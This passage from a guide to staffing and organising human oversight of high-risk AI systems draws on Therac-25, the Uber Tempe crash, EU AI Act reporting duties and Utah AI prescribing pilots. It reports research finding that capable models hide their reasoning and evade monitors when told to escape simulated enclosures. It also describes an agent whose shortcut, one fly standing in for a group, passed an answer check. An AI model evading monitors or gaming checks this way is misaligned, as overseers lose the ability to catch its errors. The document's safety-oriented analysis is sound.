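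AECL had investigated the Hamilton accident but could not reproduce it. It suspected a faulty switch, modified the machines and told hospitals that safety had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". Yakima's physicist later wrote that, because of this claim, staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned. The staff recorded the cause of their patient's injury as unknown. Tyler put its machine back into service on 7 April 1986. Four days later it gave a second patient an overdose, and he died within three weeks.

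It is not clear how far AECL's staff were misleading hospitals and how far they were failing to inform one another, but a hospital would have received the same false reassurance either way. Investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the company had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents.

#### How hospital staff reproduced the fault

After the second Tyler overdose, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. She had typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" for electrons and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen. After much effort, they reproduced Malfunction 54 and found that it depended on the speed of the correction. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce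 it at will.

An AECL engineer tried to reproduce the malfunction the next day but could not. After Hager explained that the engineer had to edit quickly, AECL produced a similar malfunction on its own machine.

AECL could then find the cause in its code. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and a programming error made it miss changes during most of that time. If the operator finished her correction within those eight seconds, the screen showed the right treatment and the turntable moved to the position for electrons, but other settings stayed as they were for X-rays. Hager could not have seen this without the code, and AECL's engineers had not thought to type as fast as someone who had entered hundreds of prescriptions.

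News of the fault also helped physicist Frank Borger explain why the Therac-20 at the University of Chicago blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week. He found that unusual ways of editing the prescription triggered the same software error. The Therac-20's protective circuits had shut the beam off each time, so nobody was hurt. Harmless faults are worth reporting because another site may have the same fault without the protection.

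#### From a taped key to a full repair

AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor its dangers and gave no reason for disabling the key. An operator who did not know the reason might well have put the cap back.

The full repair took much longer. In January 1987, a different software error caused another fatal overdose, in Yakima. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and the software then skipped its check of the turntable. An AECL manager quoted by the FDA said the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this one too, but AECL had not yet installed them.

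Leveson and Turner conclude that correcting one error at a time would not make the machine safe, because complex software always contains another. Independent hardware protections were more valuable because they would stop an overdose whatever error caused it. An AI tool needs similar protection, such as an independent reading of urgent scans, because retraining can remove a known weakness and leave others that nobody has found.

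AECL also needed an outsider to check its repair. The FDA repeatedly asked for a documented test plan and insisted on rigorous testing after every change. When AECL sent results for its correction, an FDA reviewer noticed that they showed the opposite of what AECL claimed. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

#### What the user group changed

Hospitals formed a Therac-25 user group in 1986. At its first meeting, members complained that AECL gave them incomplete information, and AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours. Members also compared the safety devices they had added to their own machines. In a newsletter that autumn, the Marietta physicist described eight major problems and asked whether the machine relied too heavily on software for safety.

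In March 1987, AECL, the users and regulators from both countries met for a second time, reviewed all six accidents and drew up a prioritised list of modifications. A Canadian regulator recalled that they reached a consensus in one day. AECL's final repair plan included three of the hardware changes that users wanted. AECL refused to release the source code and said the computer had too little memory to keep a printed record for diagnosing faults.

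The final plan also included an independent sensor for the turntable's position. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended one in September 1985, but AECL did not announce it until February 1987.

Leveson and Turner credit the users with finding the problems and forcing AECL to respond. The group's contribution is hard to isolate, because regulators also got AECL to recommend in February 1987 that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine, which gave the company a strong commercial reason to agree. Still, the meetings gave each hospital its first account of all the accidents that did not depend on AECL's answers to individual questions.

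### The legal channel in the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a hospital in Yakima's position would have to do more than ask the manufacturer. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions. Their required next steps depend on what they find, according to the official text published by the European Commission.

| What the deployer finds | Whom it must tell | What else it must do |
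|---|---|---|
| Information relevant to the provider's monitoring | The provider | Nothing further |
| Reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk, as the Act defines it | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay | Suspend use |
| A serious incident | The provider first and immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Follow Article 73 itself if it cannot reach the provider |

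Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The system may cause an incident indirectly, so an overseer should not wait for proof that it alone caused the harm.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor how a system performs after sale, known as post-market monitoring. The provider must have a written plan and must actively and systematically collect and analyse data, including data from deployers, throughout the system's lifetime. A provider that only waits for complaints would probably not comply.

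Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause, because even a well-meant fix could destroy the evidence.

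For medical devices such as the CT tool, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Reports of injuries fall under medical-device law, so a hospital's procedure has to include both routes.

These provisions leave two gaps. The deadlines begin when someone becomes aware of an incident, so they do not apply during the 30 days in which nobody has noticed the fault. And Articles 26(5), 72 and 73 require information to go to providers and authorities, not to other hospitals. Article 20 does require a provider to inform deployers when it has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act, but that depends on the provider's own judgement, and AECL judged that its machine could not be at fault. A deployer can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to report any suspected serious fault at any site, even if unconfirmed.

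Article 26(5) does not apply yet, but nothing prevents a hospital from agreeing the same arrangements with its supplier now.

### What developers need from a report

In 2008, Bettenburg, Just and colleagues surveyed experienced developers and fault reporters on three open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, for *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* and received 466 replies. The middle column of the table gives the share of developers who ranked an item among the three most helpful, out of those who had used it when fixing faults. The last column gives the share of reporters who ranked an item among the three most difficult to provide, out of those who had supplied it.

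| Item in the report | Most helpful to developers | Most difficult for reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce the fault | 83% | 51% |
| Stack trace, a list of the routines running when a program failed | 57% | 24% |
| Test case that triggers the fault | 51% | 75% |
| Description of what the software did | 33% | 2% |

Reporters knew what developers wanted, as the two groups' rankings of importance agreed closely (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings). But how often reporters supplied an item had almost no relation to how important developers considered it (−0.04). A reminder to write better reports would therefore do little. Reporters need help collecting the evidence, such as a button in the CT tool that saves the scan, output, version and settings, so that the radiologist has to add only what the software cannot record.

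A later study, *The significance of bug report elements*, interviewed 35 developers and surveyed 305. It also found that developers most value a description of the crash, steps or test cases that reproduce it, and stack traces. They gave the software version less weight. Reports of AI faults probably need different priorities. A model that misses a bleed on a scan has not crashed and leaves no stack trace, and it may give a different result for the same scan after an update. The closest substitute is the exact input with the model's version and output.

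Developers in the 2008 survey were also not very worried about duplicate reports, which often added useful information. Duplicates are even more valuable for AI, because a single wrong output proves little. A department should not discourage radiologists from reporting a fault just because it is already in the catalogue.

### Whether sharing makes repairs faster and systems more reliable

Sharing can be essential to a particular repair, as it was in Tyler, but there is much less evidence about how much it helps on average.

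Bettenburg and colleagues examined 150,000 reports from the same three projects. Among the faults that developers fixed, those whose reports included stack traces or were easier to read took less time. But developers' quality ratings of 289 reports had almost no correlation with the time to a fix (0.002 to 0.068). Developers may fix an urgent fault quickly despite a poor report, and may take a long time to fix a difficult one even when the report is excellent. Faults that leave a stack trace may also be easier to find, so the data do not show that adding a trace to a report would speed up the repair.

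Research on joint teams has a similar weakness. In software, "DevOps" refers to close cooperation between the people who build a service and those who run it, sometimes in a single team. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research programme now at Google, which surveys software professionals about their practices and results, including how quickly they restore a failed service. Such surveys can show that teams with certain practices recover faster, but not that the practices are the cause, because a company with skilled engineers and enough money may have both better cooperation and faster recovery.

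#### An industrial study of defect records

*Learning from Past Mistakes* (Goruslu, October 2026) tested whether feedback on past faults reduces new ones. At a large software company, Goruslu used AI tools under human review to classify 374 resolved defects by type and by the human error behind them. Developers received private messages about the errors that recurred in their own work. The study compared 19 developers' work in the three months before and after the messages began.

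| Defects per completed task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All defects | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Types that the feedback targeted | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| All other types, by subtraction | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Defects became less frequent for 16 of the 19 developers. The whole improvement was in the types of error that the messages mentioned. The feedback could have caused this, but so could chance, because the messages covered each developer's most frequent errors, and unusually high counts tend to fall when measured again. The study also had no control group, and the company improved its code reviews and other processes over the same period. Goruslu therefore calls the result a tentative association.

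Even if the feedback caused the whole improvement, the result is about how many defects developers introduce, not how quickly they repair them. The lessons came from the company's own defect records, and developers had no direct exchange with the people using the software.

#### When AI developers could learn from users

*Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, a field study by Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, followed the same AI developers through two projects at a large fashion company from 2019 to 2023. In both projects, the developers needed knowledge from staff over whom they had no authority.

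In one project, developers built a tool to help ten "allocators" distribute products among about 180 shops. Allocation was the core of their work, they did it in similar ways, and all ten reported to one manager, who told them to make time for the developers. The allocators consistently complained about poor sales forecasts. The developers built a better forecasting tool, and the allocators adopted it widely.

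The other project was a tool for scheduling staff in the same shops. Shop managers, district managers and finance staff disagreed about what made a good schedule. The developers chose nine shop managers to interview but reached only five, who had little time for them because scheduling was a minor part of their job. The tool took a long time to develop and had no discernible effect on the managers' performance, and the company decided to buy one elsewhere.

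Shop managers had to enter figures into a spreadsheet that limited working hours. One admitted to adjusting the numbers until the spreadsheet showed the target she needed. A developer who looked only at the records could have concluded that managers were following the model. Developers who monitor an AI tool through its logs can make the same mistake if radiologists click "accept" to clear a flag they have ignored.

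Narayanan and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to clear responsibility, how central the task was to people's jobs, and how uniformly they did it. This is plausible, but the researchers studied two projects at one company, so they cannot separate these factors from others, such as the difference between ten allocators and 180 shop managers. They also studied how people build tools, not how they repair faults.

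#### The missing measurements for AI

None of these studies compared how long AI faults lasted, from first wrong output to working correction, with and without close contact between operators and developers. It is also unclear how often a retrained model gets cases wrong that the old one handled correctly, or how many affected operators hear about a fault before it is fixed.

Deployers can collect some of this information themselves by recording when each fault first occurred, when someone noticed it, when the developer diagnosed it and when a tested correction came into use. They can often estimate the first date afterwards by checking older cases. A hospital group could then introduce joint reviews at a randomly chosen half of its sites and compare the intervals between these dates with those at the other sites. Sharing knowledge probably speeds up the repair of faults that depend on local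 conditions, but the size of the effect is not yet known.

### Choosing a channel

A deployer can pass knowledge to the developer in four main ways.

| Channel | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket queue | Routine faults, and a dated record of every report | An urgent report may wait unread, and the form may not ask for the detail that matters |
| Named contact on each side | Urgent faults, and symptoms that are hard to describe in writing | It fails when the contact is away, and calls leave no record unless someone makes one |
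| Regular joint review | Patterns across many cases, and decisions about which faults to repair first | It is too slow for a dangerous fault |
| Embedded developer, who works at the site for a time | A new system, or a fault that engineers cannot reproduce elsewhere | It is expensive, and the developer sees only one site's way of working |

For most high-risk systems, a ticket queue and a named contact on each side are the sensible minimum. If a fault causes 4 wrong outputs a day and tickets wait five days in the queue, the system produces 20 more wrong outputs before an engineer reads the report. The contacts need deputies, and the developer's contact must be able to get an engineer's attention the same day. The hospital's contact must be able to free a radiologist to answer questions, much as the allocators' manager did for his staff.

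Joint reviews are worth adding when the system handles many cases or several sites use it. Monthly meetings would suit the CT tool. The agenda would be the catalogue's open entries, and someone who can commit the developer to a repair date would attend. Hospitals that use the same tool should also meet occasionally without the supplier to compare what the supplier has told each of them.

Few hospitals can justify a permanent embedded developer, but they can negotiate the right to a visit from an engineer if nobody can reproduce a serious fault within, say, two working days. After the first Tyler overdose, two AECL engineers spent a day running tests on the machine and could not produce Malfunction 54. Hager later succeeded by going through the treatment with the operator. A visiting engineer should therefore begin by asking the person who saw the fault to repeat exactly what they did, at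 their normal speed.

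## Giving overseers enough time, staff and authority

Training, runbooks and a contact at the developer are of little use to an overseer who has two minutes for a six-minute check, or who needs a manager's permission to stop the system. The EU AI Act sets no figures for time or staff, so each deployer has to work out how much time and how many people the job needs, and what overseers may do without asking for approval.

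### Working out how many people the job needs

Suppose a system produces 600 cases a day and a proper review takes six minutes. The number of people on duty should be:

people = (cases × minutes per case) ÷ (60 × productive hours per person)

The reviews take 60 hours. An eight-hour shift might leave five hours for reviewing after meals, short breaks, handover and log entries, so the work needs 12 people. If the department has only four, they have 20 hours between them, or two minutes per case.

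Even 12 people would fall behind, because some cases need a second opinion, some days are busier than average and there are always some staff away. The table accounts for these factors one at a time, using illustrative figures.

| What the plan covers | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 60 hours ÷ 5 | 12 on duty |
| Escalation: 1 case in 20 takes 20 extra minutes | (60 + 10) hours ÷ 5 | 14 on duty |
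| Surges: 20 per cent more cases on a busy day | 84 hours ÷ 5 | 17 on duty |
| Absence: 15 per cent of staff on leave, ill or in training | 17 ÷ 0.85 | 20 employed |

Escalation hurts a small team most. On an ordinary day, it takes up 10 of the 20 hours the four reviewers have between them, which leaves one minute for each case instead of two. On a busy day, it leaves 40 seconds for each case.

Staffing based on daily totals can also leave too few reviewers at busy times. If 150 of the 600 cases arrive between nine and ten in the morning and each needs a decision within about an hour, roughly 15 people have to be reviewing during that hour, even if few cases arrive in the afternoon.

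The result depends heavily on the six-minute figure. A manager should set it by timing experienced overseers as they check all the relevant evidence, and should include cases that turn out to be difficult. The current average is a poor guide because overseers who are short of time may already be skipping checks.

Having one person watch a live system day and night takes 168 hours of staff time a week. If each person watches for seven hours a shift, works five shifts a week and is absent 15 per cent of the time, this requires six people. If the employer limits watching to four hours a shift because attention fades, it requires ten, although they can do other work for the rest of the shift.

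#### Hurrying through every case or checking fewer

A team of four can review 600 cases for two minutes each or 200 cases for six minutes each. Suppose 12 of the 600 outputs are wrong, and a six-minute review catches 80 per cent of errors while a two-minute review catches 20 per cent. These rates are invented, and the comparison leaves out escalation.

| How four people spend the day | Wrong outputs among the cases they review | Wrong outputs caught |
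|---|---|---|
| All 600 cases, two minutes each | 12 | 2.4 |
| 200 random cases, six minutes each | 4 | 3.2 |
| 200 cases that the error catalogue marks as risky, six minutes each | 9 | 7.2 |

Fully reviewing a random sample of 200 cases works better than hurrying through all 600 if a hurried review catches less than a third of what a full one would. A department that samples also knows that nobody has checked the other 400 cases, whereas managers may believe that every case had a real review if someone has signed off all 600.

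Overloaded reviewers may take shortcuts. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune attributes their use of AI to the volume of work, though the dismissals don't prove that. An employer who sees reviews getting faster should find out why before cutting staff.

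### Who may override and who may stop the system

An overseer's authority has several parts. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study of AI agents for the research institute Data & Society, advise organisations to specify who can halt a process, withdraw the system's access to other software, order a rerun, inspect its records and contest an output before anyone relies on it. The same approach works for simpler systems. For the head-CT tool, the rules might be:

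| Action | Who may take it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | Any radiologist | None, but log any error that could have affected a patient |
| Suspend the tool on one scanner | CT lead, or the duty consultant if the lead does not answer | No prior approval |
| Suspend the tool everywhere | The same two people | No prior approval, but tell the medical director within an hour |
| Return the tool to use | CT lead and a second senior radiologist | Evidence that the fault has gone |

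Restarting a system should require more evidence than stopping it. A hospital in Tyler, Texas, restarted its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine without knowing what had caused a patient's overdose, and the machine soon overdosed a second patient.

The department must also be able to work without the system. If recruiters cannot read 600 applications a day without their scoring tool, the person with the power to suspend it will be very reluctant to do so. The staffing plan should therefore cover who would do the extra work during a suspension, or which work could wait.

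#### Protecting people who stop it wrongly

A sensible rule for stopping a dangerous system will produce many unnecessary stops. Let p be the chance that the fault is real, H the harm from carrying on if it is, and C the cost of stopping if it isn't. Stopping is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If carrying on with a real fault would do nine times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, stopping the system is justified once the chance of a fault reaches 10 per cent. Nine out of ten stops made at that threshold will turn out to be unnecessary. If managers treat each of those as a mistake, overseers will wait until they are nearly certain, by which time more patients may have been harmed.

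An employer that already promises not to punish honestly reported errors can extend that promise, in writing, to anyone who stopped the system because of something they saw, used the agreed procedure and recorded their reasons promptly. The promise should also cover anyone who honestly decided to let the system keep running. Individual productivity targets should exclude stops and overrides, since a bonus for speed can discourage them as effectively as a reprimand. The employer can also agree to pay for legal advice and insurance.

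Overseers need to know that the protection exists. A month before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber sent a memo reminding supervisors that tired test drivers could go home without being disciplined. According to US accident investigators, this was the company's only communication with those drivers about fatigue.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road away from any crosswalk. The car hit her. The crash, officially documented in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how an organisation can train an overseer properly and then undermine the job through staffing and supervision.

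Uber called the person in the driving seat a "vehicle operator", but her job was oversight. She had to watch the road and the automated system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected something about 107 metres ahead, but it never classified the woman as a pedestrian |
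| 3.9 seconds | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have had the woman in view |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent and held back its brakes for one second to allow for a false alarm |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

When the one-second delay ended, the system still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if braking could prevent a crash altogether. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. These decisions left safety almost entirely dependent on one person's attention. In Volvo's simulations, the disabled system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

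The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors. She had completed a three-week training course that included obstacles such as motorised dummies simulating pedestrians, some of them crossing away from crosswalks. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

#### From two operators to one

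Until the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber said that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough, and that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

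The NTSB found that the change had removed a safeguard and given the remaining operator more to do, including occasionally looking away from the road to use the tablet. A second person could have spotted a hazard and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television. Phone records show that her account was streaming a show throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds.

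#### How Uber supervised its operators

Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks still identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash.

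Those 18 cases were a warning about the job as well as about the people doing it. An employer that repeatedly finds overseers on their phones should suspect that the work does not hold their attention. Uber changed much of this before it resumed testing in December 2018:

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two, with separate duties |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of recordings | An alert after several seconds of looking away, and a report to the supervisor |
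| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 at most | 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
| Raising a safety concern | Operators could report rule-breaking by themselves or colleagues | Any employee could also ask for testing to stop |

The NTSB judged that the second operator and the live attention checks began to address Uber's oversight failings. Uber also added a right to ask for a halt, but this gives limited authority because someone else still makes the decision.

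#### Who took the blame

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also faulted Uber's supervision and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The NTSB doesn't determine legal liability. Only the operator faced criminal charges. An Arizona prosecutor said in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

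It is fair to hold the operator partly responsible, because she had broken a clear rule and the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash. But the NTSB also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and the people who removed the second operator had more power than she did to reduce that risk.

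### Moral crumple zones

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it.

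The Tempe operator fits the description only in part, because she could see the road and had working controls. A reviewer who has 40 seconds for each case fits it better. If that reviewer approves a harmful output, the log will record the reviewer's name and the time, but probably not the staffing decision that made a proper check impossible.

Before anything goes wrong, an employer can check whether the overseer would have the information, time and permission to prevent each error they might have to answer for. If any of these is missing, responsibility for the error belongs with whoever can supply it. Minutes of the meeting that set the staffing level should record who approved it and how much review time they expected it to provide.

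### Matching effort to evidence in Utah

Reviewing every case indefinitely is expensive, and if the system proves reliable, much of the effort finds nothing. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot that starts with full review and relaxes it in stages. An AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), published in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the three stages. The last column applies the rule of thumb used earlier for missed bleeds (three divided by the number of cases checked) to the rate of wrong prescriptions.

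| Patients | Physician's review | Upper limit by the end of the stage, if no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | 3 per cent |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6 per cent |
| After the 500th | Checks a sample every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

Full approval protects patients while little is known about the system. Later, an error can reach a patient before a physician sees it, which is easier to accept for an acne cream than for many other drugs. The figures assume that the physicians recognise every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones. Reviewing the prescription may not reveal a harmful reaction that appears weeks later.

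The weekly sample also has to be large enough. If 1 per cent of prescriptions are wrong, a sample of 20 has only an 18 per cent chance of including even one of them.

In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Published descriptions of its safeguards differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note from the law firm Dinsmore, reports that physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that random checks of about 10 per cent follow.

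The second version would provide much better evidence, because a system that correctly renews 250 prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs may still make mistakes with antidepressants. A hospital that stages its own reviews should likewise keep a separate count for each kind of case on which the system might perform differently.

It should also decide in advance what would make it tighten the review again, such as a serious error or a major update. The decision to relax review should depend on what the physicians found, not just on reaching the hundredth patient. The budget also has to cover full review in the first stage. For the 600-case system, full review takes 60 hours a day and a 10 per cent sample takes six, so a department that hires only enough staff for the sample cannot do the full review needed to justify relying on it.

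Even a precise review schedule may leave legal responsibility unclear. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello explains that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems, but courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI is too. A physician who agrees to check a weekly sample should ask who is responsible for the prescriptions they don't check.

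### When more people would not be enough

Extra staff can add hours of review but cannot make anyone react faster. An intervention works only if the overseer can notice the problem, decide and act before harm occurs. In the Uber crash in Tempe, an operator who relied on the system to recognise the emergency would have had 1.2 seconds to do so. The draft European standard on oversight has a clause for cases in which real-time intervention is infeasible. A deployer in that position needs automatic protection, such as the braking that Uber had switched off.

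AI systems can also produce more output than a team of any realistic size can read. AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal, produce long records of what they did. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words in total. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them. If the 600 daily cases produced records of that length, reading them all would take 300 hours a day, or 60 people working five productive hours each.

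#### Right answers from the wrong method

Some errors are hard to see however much time the overseer has. Passi and Singh observed biologists and computer scientists testing AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range. The team discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent had worked.

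In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher could quickly check the labels on a graph, where the lines for the left and right legs should rise and fall in opposite phase because a walking fly alternates them. But this check would miss a common programming error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the graph will still look plausible.

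Passi and Singh divide the oversight of agents into three practices, each with its own limits.

| Practice | What the overseer does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, before the agent starts | Limits its tools, data and spending, and explains the task | Brief instructions leave room for wrong assumptions, and very detailed ones defeat the purpose of delegating |
| Monitoring, while it works | Watches for a few signs that the work is going wrong | Plans and data change faster than a person can follow |
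| Auditing, afterwards | Reconstructs how the agent reached its result | Records are long and scattered, and the harm may already have happened |

They argue that builders too often offer pause buttons and approval requests without helping users understand when to use them. The fieldwork supports this, but it is limited evidence about high-risk systems. The team members were experts who had designed the tasks themselves, and they examined the results of benchmark tests afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously. The cases show how checking only the final answer can miss errors, but not how often this happens or how well a hospital's overseers would do.

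#### Using AI to watch AI

Since people cannot read everything an agent does, developers often have another AI model review its actions and written reasoning, and block or report anything suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that such checks can catch it doing something undesirable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. The most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models that AISI told to escape from weak simulated enclosures also evaded a monitor more often when it saw only their actions.

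AISI had warned of such a decline in May in *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties have since weakened faster than they anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which studies how developers build and train models, reaches a similar conclusion. It measured how well models reason without writing their steps down and how well they control what they write. These measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

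A hospital that lets an AI agent order scans or rearrange appointments should test its monitor with each new model before upgrading, because a monitor that worked with one model may not work with the next. This does not apply to a tool that only marks bleeds on a scan, since it has no written reasoning to monitor.

### Whether oversight can make a bad system look acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies require, such as reliably spotting a wrong recommendation. If the oversight does not work, he argued, requiring it gives false reassurance, helps governments justify flawed or controversial algorithms, and lets agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the human overseer.

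*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites evidence for the first objection. In a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee-ligament tears on scans, automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that the second problem is hard to detect because a regulator can see that an employer assigned and trained someone, but cannot easily see whether that person can catch an error.

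The reply is that such results come from particular working conditions, which employers can change. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight imply that it can work where an organisation meets them. Germany's rules for driverless vehicles are an example of designing for such conditions, since they don't require the supervisor to take over instantly.

The two positions are closer than they appear. Green does not want to remove people from decisions, but he would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before it starts. People who believe that oversight works under the right conditions have little reason to object to showing that those conditions exist. The two sides still disagree about how often organisations will pay for those conditions, and the Polish job centres and Uber both give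 reason for pessimism. A deployer should therefore not count an overseer as a safeguard in its case for using a system until it has evidence that the overseer catches errors under normal working conditions.

### What to do if oversight cannot work

A deployer that cannot provide effective oversight of a system as planned has four options.

| Option | When it suits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the use | Errors or serious harms are concentrated in certain cases | People handle the excluded cases |
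| Slow the system | The harm comes sooner than a person can react | Lower output and longer waits |
| Review samples | Single errors do limited harm and are reversible | Most individual errors go unnoticed |
| Do not deploy | Errors are grave or irreversible, and no other safeguard would stop them | The benefits of the system |

Utah's pilots are deliberately narrow. Nolla's system is limited to a short list of acne treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled or addictive substances, and changes to treatment plans. Narrowing a system's scope also saves reviewers' time. If a department limits the 600-case system to the 200 cases that its overseers can review properly, four people are enough for the ordinary reviews, but not to handle escalations or cover absences as well.

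After the crash, Uber restricted its test cars to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters and cut their top speed from 45 to 25 mph, which gives an operator 1.8 times as long to react over the same distance. An organization can similarly slow software by holding each consequential action in a queue until someone approves it. This works only if approvers have time to examine each action, so the organization needs to calculate staffing for the queue separately.

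Sampling is good for measuring how often a system goes wrong, but it does little for people whose cases aren't sampled. Checking a random 10 per cent of decisions leaves about nine in ten wrong decisions unchecked. That may be tolerable if those affected can easily recognise an error and have it corrected, but not if the system misses a bleed, because the patient may not know anything is wrong until the damage is permanent.

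A department that needs 20 reviewers but can pay for only four should not deploy the system unless it can safely narrow, slow or sample the work. It can reconsider if the developer adds a reliable automatic safeguard or if a trial shows that reviews can safely take less time.

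## Testing competence and keeping it up

Even when overseers have enough time and authority, a department may not know whether they catch errors. Many employers rely on records they already hold, such as training attendance and override rates, but neither measures how often overseers catch errors.

Attendance at training does not show that someone learned the material. An accountant interviewed for *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) said she often stopped paying attention during internal training because her firm's software already handled the subject.

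An override rate alone doesn't show how good a reviewer is, because it counts rejections of both wrong and sound outputs. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer who rejects 107 may catch eight of the errors, while someone who rejects 107 at random would have the same override rate and catch about one. The rate should fall when an update makes the system more accurate, but it may also fall because of productivity targets, which Gaube and colleagues warn can reward quick acceptance. A sudden change is therefore worth investigating.

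### Measuring detection

To measure detection, a department needs a set of outputs it already knows to be right or wrong. It then counts how many of each kind the overseer rejects. The table shows d′, the sensitivity measure introduced earlier, for two reviewers who each see 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
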